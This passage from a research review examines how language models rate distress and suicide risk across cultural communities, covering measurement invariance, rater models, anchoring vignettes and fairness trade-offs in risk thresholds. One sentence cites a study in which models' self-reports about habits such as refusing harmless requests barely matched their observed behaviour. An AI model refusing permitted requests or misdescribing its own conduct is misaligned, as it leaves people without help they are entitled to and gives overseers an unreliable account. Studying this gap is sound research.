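The researchers found most of the posts with keywords and a language model, which favoured obvious distress and probably made this difference smaller. In the 240 posts drawn at random, the odds ratio for matching the community's label rose to 1.32, and some communities showed much larger differences. Fathers' odds of seeing distress in posts on the fathers' forum were about seven times those of outsiders, though the confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 22. Non-binary readers' odds of matching their community's label were about three times those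 of outsiders. In the full sample, however, parents had the largest advantages, so it is unclear which communities differ most.

The researchers examined 60 posts on which the groups disagreed strongly. In one, a pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*. Mothers rated her distress as moderate or worse, while outsiders saw none. In other cases, insiders gave the lower rating. Veterans rated the distress in a post about the yearly ordeal of Independence Day fireworks as mild, while outsiders put it in the top category. A rule that raised or lowered every rating for a community would not correct both kinds of error.

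Shared identity may not explain the insiders' advantage. The researchers told only the insiders which forum a post came from, and insiders who did not already use that forum spent 5 to 10 minutes browsing it. Outsiders given the same information might have done as well. Insiders who were new to the forum matched the label 82.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who already used it, so insiders did not need long experience of the forum. To separate the effects of identity and information, researchers would need to tell half of each group where the posts came from.

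The insiders' advantage also does not show that they were right, because the label came from other insiders and nobody asked the writers how they felt. Insiders often disagreed with one another, most of all in the women's forum.

### How the models compared with community readers

Aquilina and colleagues then compared models with the insiders' labels. They tested three versions each of three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three proprietary models. On a measure that weights the three severity levels equally, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels slightly better than a typical insider did (0.62 and 0.61 against 0.57). The direction of the models' errors varied widely.

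| Rater | Too high, all posts | Too low, all posts | Too high, random posts | Too low, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, combined | 18% | 19% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 23.2% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
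| Ministral-3-8B (reasoning) | 33.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B (reasoning) | 42.5% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 5.1% |

The open-weight models were least accurate on milder posts. When insiders saw no distress or mild distress, these models were right only 31% to 44% of the time, and most of their errors overstated the distress. Their accuracy in this range was higher on the random posts, at 54%. Outsiders' errors were balanced between too high and too low, so the models were not simply reproducing the outsiders' pattern of errors.

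GPT-5's ratings were balanced overall, but it often erred at both ends of the scale. It rated about half the posts where insiders saw no distress as showing some, and it underrated 39% of those in the top category. With more reasoning, the share it underrated in the top category rose to 47%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because errors can only be too high on posts with no distress and too low on posts in the top category. The evidence of upward bias is stronger for Olmo, which overrated more than ten times as many posts as it underrated across the full sample.

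The researchers also told the open-weight models which community a post came from, asked them to take its perspective and showed them examples. Overrating fell in all six communities, but the models underrated more posts. In the women's forum, underrating rose from 8% to 17%. Total error fell in five communities, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and rose in the men's forum. These changes could make the models less suitable for suicide-risk screening, where a missed case may do more harm than a false alarm.

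All the readers lived in one country and judged posts in English, so the study cannot show whether a model treats Korean and American writers alike. Newer models have replaced all the proprietary ones tested and may err in different directions. The method should stay useful longer than the error rates, because evaluators can run new models on the same posts.

### Should there be one standard or several?

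Aquilina and colleagues treat disagreement between communities as information that a single label would erase. Jafari and colleagues make a similar case about experts. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies after a shared training session, and agreement was poor on all eight measures (ICC 0.09 to 0.30). Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

Interviews with the psychiatrists suggested their priorities differed. One put avoiding harm first, another wanted replies that would lead people to seek help, and a third stressed cultural context. The third gave 92% of replies a score of 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because few reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would therefore not reflect any one psychiatrist's view of a good reply.

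The case for one standard is that people at equal risk should have the same chance of getting help. A community that values toughness may play down symptoms that are dangerous anywhere. One veteran in Aquilina and colleagues' study wrote about feeling like a fraud and having "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Other veterans rated the distress as mild, although the instructions put any thoughts of self-harm in the top category, so their rating was probably the wrong one to check a model against. Qwen3 at first chose the top category, which counted as an error. It changed its answer to no distress when given the community's examples.

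Experts can also agree more than Jafari and colleagues' results suggest. Their psychiatrists judged how a chatbot should reply, which involves values as well as facts. The Korean psychiatrists, who rated patients' symptoms, agreed closely. Clear criteria may help raters agree on replies too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between human raters who used criteria developed with clinicians to judge replies to users with psychosis.

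For decisions about suicide risk, it is better for evaluators to have community readers establish what a message means, and then to apply one clinical standard to that meaning. Mothers can explain that a joke about *Alien* expresses real fear, and veterans can explain which complaints about fireworks are routine. Neither group's tolerance for distress should determine whether someone with thoughts of self-harm gets help. When readers disagree about what a message means, evaluators should keep their separate ratings and give a model credit for asking the writer what they meant.

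## How can invariance tests be applied to a model?

Psychologists designed invariance tests for people who fill in questionnaires. A language model can have one of three roles in such a test. As a measure, it scores texts written by many people, much as a questionnaire would. As a rater, it judges the same texts that human raters judge. As a respondent, it answers a questionnaire.

| Role of the model | Unit of analysis | What invariance would mean |
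|---|---|---|
| Measure | The people who wrote the texts | Equally distressed people get the same expected score in every group |
| Rater | Each rating of a text | Relative to the human raters, the model is equally strict with every group's texts |
| Respondent | Models, or people that a model simulates | The questions reflect the same attribute in models as in people |

A model that fills in a depression questionnaire describes itself or an invented person, so its answers reveal little about how it would rate a user's distress. Only the other two designs test judgments of distress.

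### The model as a measure

Suppose a model scores each person's writing and a service flags everyone who reaches 60. The score depends only on the person's severity, θ (theta), which was η in the factor model:

score = τ + λθ

Severity has a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in all three groups. Only the model's intercept τ and loading λ differ between the groups.

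| Intercept | Loading | Average score | Severity needed for a flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 2.3% |

Of 1,000 people in each group, the service would flag 159 in the first and 23 in each of the other two, although all three groups are equally distressed. The lower intercept shows up as a lower average score, but the lower loading doesn't, so an audit that compared averages would miss it. Checking how well the model ranks people within each group would miss both problems, because the ranking is perfect in all three.

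The remedies also differ. Adding 10 points to every score corrects for the lower intercept. With the lower loading, a threshold of 55 would flag the right people, but someone with a severity of 3 would still score 65 instead of 80, so a clinician would underestimate how ill they were.

To estimate the intercept and loading, evaluators need information about severity from outside the model. They can ask the people who supply the texts to fill in the PHQ-9 as well, and then treat the model's score, m, as a tenth indicator next to the nine items, with its own loading and intercept:

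m = τₘ + λₘθ + εₘ

Analysts fit the factor model for all ten indicators to both groups at once, and test the AI model's loading and intercept with the same steps they use for any item. If only the intercept differs between the groups, the estimated difference is the threshold shift in points.

The result depends on whether the questionnaire measures distress equally accurately in each group. Suppose people in one group understate their distress by half a standard deviation on all nine items, while a model with an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10 scores their texts correctly. People with an estimated severity of 0 then have a true severity of 0.5, so the model gives them 55. The analyst expects 50 and concludes that the model overrates the group. If these people also understate their distress by the same amount in their writing, the model gives them 50 and passes the test, even though it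 underestimates their distress.

This design can reveal a problem that agreement with a questionnaire hides. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues point out in *From prediction to measurement* that a model trained to predict questionnaire scores will use any clue that helps, including signs of a writer's gender, income or education. They compare this to a depression scale that counts the respondent's gender as an item because more women have depression diagnoses. The item could improve the scale's predictions, but equally depressed men and women would get different scores, which would appear in a multi-group test as different intercepts.

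Some models score each symptom separately, and analysts could fit a factor model to those scores alone. This is a weaker test because it misses errors that all the symptom scores share. Such errors may be common if, as Lin suspects, models rate every symptom from one overall impression.

### The model as a rater

When several raters judge the same texts, analysts can compare the model with people without a questionnaire from the writers. The many-facet Rasch model splits each rating into four parts:

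log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that a rater chooses answer k, such as "moderate", over the answer just below it, such as "mild". For a distress scale, θₙ would be the distress in text n, δᵢ (delta) would be how much distress it takes to endorse item i, and αⱼ (alpha) would be how strict rater j is. A strict rater needs to see more distress before giving a high rating. Here τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to answer k, not an intercept.

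To test for bias, analysts subtract a further term, βⱼₘ (beta), for rater j's extra strictness towards texts from group m. Suppose that, before this term is subtracted, a model is equally likely to call a text mild or moderate. If β is 0.7 for the writer's group, the odds of "moderate" fall by half, and its probability drops from 50% to 33%. A positive β means the model has a higher threshold for that group's texts, relative to the raters who set the scale.

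*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this method to study hate speech. The data came from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 5,990 of the comments on the same items. The researchers fixed each comment's score and each item's difficulty at the values from the human ratings, so any remaining difference came from the models.

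On a smaller set of 70 comments, all nine models were less strict than the median human, meaning they saw hatefulness more readily. Strictness also depended on whom a comment targeted. Of the 126 interaction terms (14 target groups for each of nine models), 82 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine models were less strict than their overall level predicted when a comment targeted Muslims, and they were generally stricter when it targeted gay people, opposite errors that a single accuracy figure would not show.

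The models agreed closely with one another on the item about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the steps between its five answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. Scales from "no distress" to "severe" could have the same fault, so evaluators should check the order of the steps before they compare groups. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly stricter, lowering the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

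A study of distress would have to adapt the design, because β would refer to the writer's group rather than the group a comment targets. The choice of human raters would also matter more, because if they all come from outside the writers' culture, a β of zero shows only that the model makes the same errors as outsiders.

Leaving people out altogether would be worse. If nine models all underrated the distress in Nepali texts by the same amount, an analysis of the models alone would make those texts appear to show less distress than they do. It would reveal only differences between the models' biases.

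### The model as a respondent

Researchers increasingly give models human personality and mental health questionnaires and interpret the scores as traits. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should stop. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

They argue that developers choose and score the questions of a psychological test using data from a particular human population. Before interpreting a new population's scores in the same way, researchers have to show that the questions relate to the trait being measured in the same way there. Models may fail this invariance test because the questions work differently for them, or because they have no such trait.

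Similar average scores in models and humans are poor evidence that they share a trait. On a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, human averages are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse.

As an illustration, the researchers gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive. In a human sample, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, which means the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. Across GPT-4's runs, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. The researchers conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality, whatever the reason for the lower loading.

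This objection does not apply when a model scores people's texts, because people are still being measured, but it does apply to studies that compare a model's own "psychology" across languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English scores by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest shift was in Arabic, where the models put more weight on God's love as a source of self-worth. In Japanese, their optimism scores were 6.4% lower.

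These shifts show that language affects the answers, but not why. Arabic training texts may emphasize religion more, or machine translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. Xie and colleagues compared average scores and did not test whether the items had the same loadings in each language. All six models are also now old.

Even reliable self-reports may not predict a model's behaviour well. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. The 25 models' answers formed five reliable scales, but on average the scores correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. An evaluator should therefore directly test how a model rates distress, instead of asking it whether it is sensitive to cultural differences.

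Researchers also ask models to answer as simulated people. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 survey questions as respondents from 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only age, gender and birth year, the models' country averages did not track the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but more detailed profiles did not consistently improve the results. The models could still barely predict how individuals within a country differed. An invariance test on such data would mostly examine the model's assumptions about each country.

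The study also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions because the prompt gave only a range of numbers. Naming the ends of the scale in words fixed this. The same error could affect distress ratings, so a prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 should state, in every language, which end means severe distress.

### Repeated runs and small variances

Having a model score the same text a hundred times does not increase the number of people sampled. Suppose evaluators have texts from 20 people in each of two groups and score each text 100 times. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 between people and 2 between runs, and the groups' averages differ by 2 points.

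If the analyst treats the 2,000 scores per group as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, and the gap looks highly significant. But the study has only 20 people per group, so the correct standard error is about 3.2 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Running the model more times reduces the noise in each person's score, but a precise comparison between groups requires more people.

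The same applies when the model is the respondent. Contreras asked each question 30 times but weighted the answers so that each model counted once, so the sample size was 25. Even those models were not fully independent, since some came from the same developer. Without OpenAI's four models, the wordiness scale no longer had good internal consistency. The GPT-4 example is more extreme, because all 100 runs came from one model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating runs as a population is disputable.

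Small variation between runs can also make a trivial difference look very large. Cohen's d, a common effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Suppose a model scores one text on the PHQ-9 scale many times in two languages, with averages of 12.0 and 12.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The difference is only 0.3 points on a 27-point scale, but d is 3, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

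A better comparison is with the variation between people. In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (2026), PHQ-9 totals had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Dividing the same difference by that figure gives a d of 0.05. Along with any standardised effect, evaluators should report the difference in points and how many people it would move across the threshold.

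If a question's answers have zero variance, its loading cannot be calculated. For 18 of the 60 personality questions, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 100 runs, so the researchers had to drop those questions.

### The difficulty of matching on true distress

Item tests compare people from two groups who have the same level of the construct. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) shows how hard this matching is even for school-type questions with correct answers. The study tested about 100 models on the same maths problems in 11 languages and the same multiple-choice questions in seven. Item response theory estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

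Suppose a model gets 80% of the answers right in English and 60% in Swahili. It may be less able in Swahili, or translation may have made the questions harder. We cannot tell which from the total score, because either would lower it. Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" in this case because language affects how well models perform.

They worked around this by choosing anchor questions, the quarter whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They used these to align the difficulty scales, then tested the remaining questions against English. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions showed DIF, but for Swahili, 69% of the multiple-choice questions did. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected by translation.

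These percentages depend on the anchors, so they would not reflect any change that affected every question equally. When a large share of items has DIF, fewer can serve as trustworthy anchors.

Invariance is even harder to test for judgments of distress. Dhar and colleagues had the same models take both versions of a test with an answer key, but studies of distress usually compare different people and have no key. Matching people by PHQ-9 total or clinician's diagnosis carries any bias in those labels into the comparison. Translating one text avoids having to match people, but it tests only the effect of language.

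### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to have everyone rate the same fixed cases. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people described in vignettes. Everyone rates the same vignettes, so systematic differences between groups' ratings show how each group uses the scale.

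King and colleagues asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below a fictional man, described in a vignette, who could not vote and who "suffers in silence". When the researchers expressed each self-rating relative to the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

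The simplest correction records only where people place themselves among the vignettes. With two vignettes, a person scores 1 if they rate themselves below the lower one, 2 if level with it, 3 if between the two, 4 if level with the higher one and 5 if above it. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that estimates the thresholds at which each kind of respondent moves from one answer to the next. Only a sample of people has to rate the vignettes for this model.

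Adjusting answers with vignettes can change conclusions about depression. *Experience and Reporting of Postnatal Depression Across Cultures* (Bluett-Duncan, Pickles and colleagues, 2023) compared 828 mothers in the United Kingdom with 549 in Bangalore, India, on a ten-item questionnaire. On the raw answers, the British mothers were 0.48 standard deviations more depressed. After adjustment, they were 0.25 standard deviations less depressed. On nine of the ten items, British mothers chose an answer above the lowest at a milder level of the symptom than Indian mothers did.

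The adjusted figure's confidence interval (0.10 to 0.39) does not account for two sources of uncertainty. The British vignette ratings came from a separate online sample of 226 mothers, recruited more than a decade after the main British study began. In a pilot, Indian mothers ranked some vignettes differently than a UK clinician did.

To use vignettes with a language model, evaluators would have it rate fixed cases as well as people's own texts. King and colleagues give a simplified formula:

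μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Here y is the score for a person's text, z₁ and z₂ are the scores for a milder and a more severe vignette, and μ (mu) is the person's severity on a scale where the milder vignette is 0 and the more severe one is 1. If the vignettes match severities of 0 and 1 in the flagging example, the formula distinguishes a shift in threshold from a real difference.

| Average score of the group's texts | Vignette scores | Interpretation |
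|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 60 | Reference group |
| 40 | 50 and 60 | The group is less distressed, by 1 standard deviation |
| 40 | 40 and 50 | The group is equally distressed, but the model scores it 10 points too low |
| 50 | 50 and 55 | The groups are equal on average, but the model underrates severe distress |

The correction rests on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. A model would have to use the scale in the same way for a tidy case description and a user's rambling message. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a vignette as showing the same level of the attribute, apart from random error. To test a model, the evaluator needs versions of the vignette for each group that differ in language or idiom but show the same severity.

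Making vignettes equally severe can conflict with making them realistic. A literal translation makes it easier to argue that two vignettes are equally severe, but it may not resemble anything people in the community would write. Rewriting a vignette with local idioms makes it more realistic, but evaluators then need community readers and clinicians to confirm that its severity has not changed.

The assumptions often fail in surveys of people. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries, using questions about mobility and cognition. Neither held between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposed showing the vignettes as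 pictures, partly to address such failures.

Vignettes also cannot correct for people who hide their own distress. A mother may rate a fictional woman's despair as severe and still tick "never" for her own, which violates response consistency. If she also leaves her despair out of her messages, a model can rate every vignette correctly and still underestimate her distress.

### How far researchers have got

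No published study appears to have run the full sequence of invariance tests on a model's distress scores across cultural groups, but some have tested related data. *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* found scalar invariance for the PHQ-9 across six survey waves, but it tested people's own answers over time. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared men and women simulated by a language model. The comparative fit index barely changed when the researchers required equal loadings (from 0.954 to 0.953), but it fell to 0.932 when they also required equal intercepts, a drop twice the usual limit. Because the people were simulated, this result concerns how a model portrays men and women.

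The rater design may be the easiest to try because Aquilina and colleagues' ratings of Reddit posts already suit it. A Rasch analysis of those ratings could estimate how strictly each model rates each community's posts, compared with insiders and with outsiders. Comparing countries would still require new data.

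## Can a risk score mean the same thing and predict equally well in every group?

A model that passed every invariance test could still predict better in some groups than in others. Equal measurement means that equally distressed people get the same expected score, whatever their group. Equal prediction means that people with the same score face the same outcome on average, such as the same chance of attempting suicide within a year. With x for the score, θ for true severity, Y for the outcome and g for the group, the two requirements are:

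Equal measurement: P(x | θ, g) = P(x | θ)

Equal prediction: P(Y | x, g) = P(Y | x)

In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed, for the factor model, that a test's scores can almost never both mean the same thing and predict equally well in every group if the groups differ in their average level. Many psychologists treated these as the same property, according to *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008).

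### Why the same score can reflect different severity

Suppose a score is the person's true severity plus random error, x = θ + ε, and the errors are equally large in both groups. Measurement is then equal. The reliability, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true severity:

ρ = Var(θ) / [Var(θ) + Var(ε)]

If someone scores above their group's average, μ, part of the distance is usually luck. On average, only a share ρ of it is real, so the best estimate of the person's severity is:

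E(θ | x) = μ + ρ(x − μ) = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ

This formula dates from 1927 and is due to the psychologist Truman Kelley. For two people with the same score, one from group A and one from group B, the term ρx cancels and the expected difference in severity is:

(1 − ρ)(μ_A − μ_B)

Suppose average severity is 10 points in group A and 5 in group B, and the measure's reliability is 0.8. Among people who score 12, expected severity is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6 in group A and 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 in group B. With a reliability of 0.5, expected severity would be 11 and 8.5. The gap disappears only if the measure is perfectly reliable or the groups have the same average severity.

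If the outcome depends only on true severity, people in group B will do better than people in group A with the same score. An analyst might conclude that the test exaggerates group B's distress, although it measures both groups the same way. Subtracting 1.25 points from every score in group B would make equal scores predict equal severity, but equally distressed people in the two groups would then get scores 1.25 points apart.

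A language model could learn to make this adjustment without anyone intending it. If a model can infer a writer's group from the text, it minimizes its errors by moving its estimate towards that group's average, as Kelley's formula does. People with a true severity of 12 would then get an average estimate of 11.6 in group A and 10.6 in group B. Training a model for accuracy can therefore create a threshold shift even when the labels are unbiased.

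A score can overpredict a group's outcomes and still understate the trait it is meant to measure. Earlier studies had found that college admissions tests overpredict the grades of ethnic minorities. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined both prediction and measurement, using test scores and first-year grades from 176 American colleges. On the maths test, Black students scored on average almost a third of a standard deviation below white students of the same estimated ability. Similarly, a model could overpredict suicide attempts in a group while giving its members lower scores than equally distressed people in other groups.

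### Equal measurement, unequal errors

Borsboom and colleagues found a related conflict in yes-or-no decisions. A test's sensitivity is the share of people in need it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves unflagged. If a test measures two groups equally well and they differ only in their average, its sensitivity is higher in the group with the higher average, and its flags there are more likely to be correct. Its specificity is higher in the other group.

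This happens because most errors occur near the cut-off. In their example, everyone's true level is above the cut-off of 0, and random error has a standard deviation of 1. The test misses 16% of people whose true level is 1 and 2% of those whose true level is 2, whatever their group. It therefore misses about 13% of people in a group with 80% at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but only about 5% in a group with those proportions reversed.

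The differences can be large. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups whose averages were one standard deviation apart and selected the top 5% or 25% of people overall. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of selected people who belonged above the cut-off differed by up to 20 points.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected some details of these results and extended them beyond bell-shaped distributions. When the spread of severity also differs between groups, the direction of the gap depends on how far each group's average is from the cut-off, relative to that group's spread.

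If an audit finds more missed cases in one country, this may be because more of that country's cases lie close to the cut-off. The finding alone doesn't show that the model interprets messages from that country differently. Comparing people whose distress is equally severe would help to separate these explanations.

### Base rates and the limits of fairness

The share of people at risk, known as the base rate, also affects how often a flag is right. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 10% of the first group and 2% of the second are at risk.

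| Group and threshold | At risk | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at risk | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% at risk, same accuracy | 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% at risk, higher threshold | 20 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 47% |

At the same accuracy, a flag is much less likely to be correct in the second group, because there are about as many false alarms but only 16 correct flags instead of 80. The last row shows the result if the service raises the second group's threshold until 47% of its flags are correct, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width among people at risk and people not at risk. False alarms fall from 98 to 9, but the test misses 12 of the 20 people at risk instead of 4.

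Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind this trade-off:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of people not at risk whom the test flags, FNR is the share of people at risk whom it misses, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have different p but the same PPV, at least one of the error rates must differ. In the second group, the test could flag only 1.8% of people not at risk, instead of 10%, if it is to keep 80% sensitivity with 47% of flags correct.

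Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that high-risk ratings were about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

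Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They required calibration within each group, so that about 20% of the people in a group who are given a 20% risk have the outcome. They also required that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who don't. A model can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those is close to true.

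Heesen and Romeijn point out that the results on risk scores follow from Bayes' theorem alone, while Borsboom and colleagues start from the stronger assumption of equal measurement. The table above is therefore a simplification. If the second group had a lower base rate because its members were less distressed on average, a test that measured both groups equally would miss a larger share of the people at risk in that group, so its sensitivity would not be 80% in both.

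These theorems do not justify every gap between groups, and calibration alone is weak evidence that a model predicts equally well in every group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that people in harder-to-predict groups tend to get less extreme scores, so services that select people by risk are likely to choose too few of them. Suppose severity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, but a model's reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, where it misses many local idioms. Each score is the model's best estimate for that person, so a score of 1.5 means an expected severity of 1.5 in both groups.

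If a service flags everyone who scores at least 1.5, it flags 47 of every 1,000 people in the first group and 9 of every 1,000 in the second. In each group, 67 of every 1,000 people have a true severity above 1.5. Neither impossibility theorem makes this gap unavoidable, since the groups are equally distressed. A model that judges distress in the second group more accurately would remedy it.

### Rare and unevenly recorded suicides

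Suicide is so rare that even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. The global rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's statement *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of prediction algorithms, most of which used health records. In the studies that followed groups of patients, the algorithms flagged 45% of people who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. The researchers then calculated results for a slightly better algorithm, 10 times as likely to flag someone who would die by suicide as someone who would not. In the general population, 0.1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among people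 leaving hospital after self-harm, the figure would be 17%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Language models that read a person's own words use different information and may do better, but they too can produce many false positives when an outcome is rare. The evidence also comes from few cultures. Thirty of the 53 studies were from the United States, and none were from Africa or Latin America.

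Base rates can differ greatly between a model's original population and a new one. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, 1.9% of patients had attempted suicide, compared with 0.1% in the sample used to validate one of the models. When an algorithm like the one above flagged someone, it would be right about 16% of the time at the 1.9% base rate and 1% of the time at the 0.1% base rate, even if it distinguished people equally well in both populations.

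Because suicide is rare, it is also hard to check a model's accuracy in each group. At the global rate, researchers would need to follow about 1.1 million people from every group for a year to observe 100 suicides in each. Attempts are more common, but a test set can still contain too few. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models had zero sensitivity for Black patients. One of the test sets contained twelve Black patients who had attempted suicide, and another contained only one, so sensitivity in that set could only be 0% or 100%.

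Larger datasets can still mislead if countries record suicides differently. WHO's *Suicide data* reports that only 86 of 183 member states have records good enough to estimate suicide rates directly. Rates for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, have to be estimated with statistical models. Officials may classify a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent, and some countries treat suicidal behaviour as a crime.

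Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How many people die by suicide each year?* that official figures miss 34.9% of suicides in low- and middle-income countries with incomplete death registration and 11.5% in high-income countries. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first has a confidence interval from 20.3% to 53%. If 100 people with the same risk score died by suicide in each kind of country, records would show about 65 deaths in the first and 88 in the second. A model that predicted the true risk perfectly would appear to overestimate it in the first kind of country, and a model trained on the records would learn to give people there lower scores.

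### One threshold or several?

A common threshold gives equally distressed people the same chance of help, provided that the score measures distress equally in each group. Local thresholds based on group averages or base rates make those chances unequal. In the example with averages of 10 and 5 and a reliability of 0.8, a service that wanted to flag people whose expected severity was at least 10 would set the cut-off at a score of 10 in group A and 11.25 in group B. A person in group B would need to be 1.25 points more distressed to have the same chance of being flagged, only because others in the group are less distressed on average.

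The main argument for local thresholds is that false alarms also do harm. If M is the cost of missing someone, F is the cost of a false alarm and p is a person's probability of being at risk, flagging them is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing someone at risk is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag anyone whose probability of being at risk is at least 10%. The same score may correspond to different probabilities in different groups, so applying this rule to every group can require different score thresholds. In the table above, the second group's higher threshold avoids 89 false alarms but misses 8 more people at risk. It does less harm than the lower threshold only if missing a person is less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

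The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguishes tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor diagnosing a patient may, and perhaps should, use information about the patient's group, because accuracy matters most. In a competition for limited places, using group to choose between two people with equal scores would be unfair. Distress scores can serve both purposes. A clinician may use a score to decide what to ask next, while a crisis team with ten appointments may use the same score to decide who gets them.

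Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that two models were less accurate for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native people. Separate thresholds for these groups could identify more of their suicides, but NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* cautions that they might also expose people at low risk to unnecessary and intrusive interventions.

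Local thresholds are easiest to justify when they correct a known measurement bias. If a model scores one group 10 points too low, lowering that group's cut-off by 10 points restores equal treatment. Setting thresholds from official suicide rates is much riskier. A country that hides many of its suicides would appear to have a low rate, so a service might raise the threshold there and miss more people. Services would also have to assign each user to a group, often by guessing from language or location.

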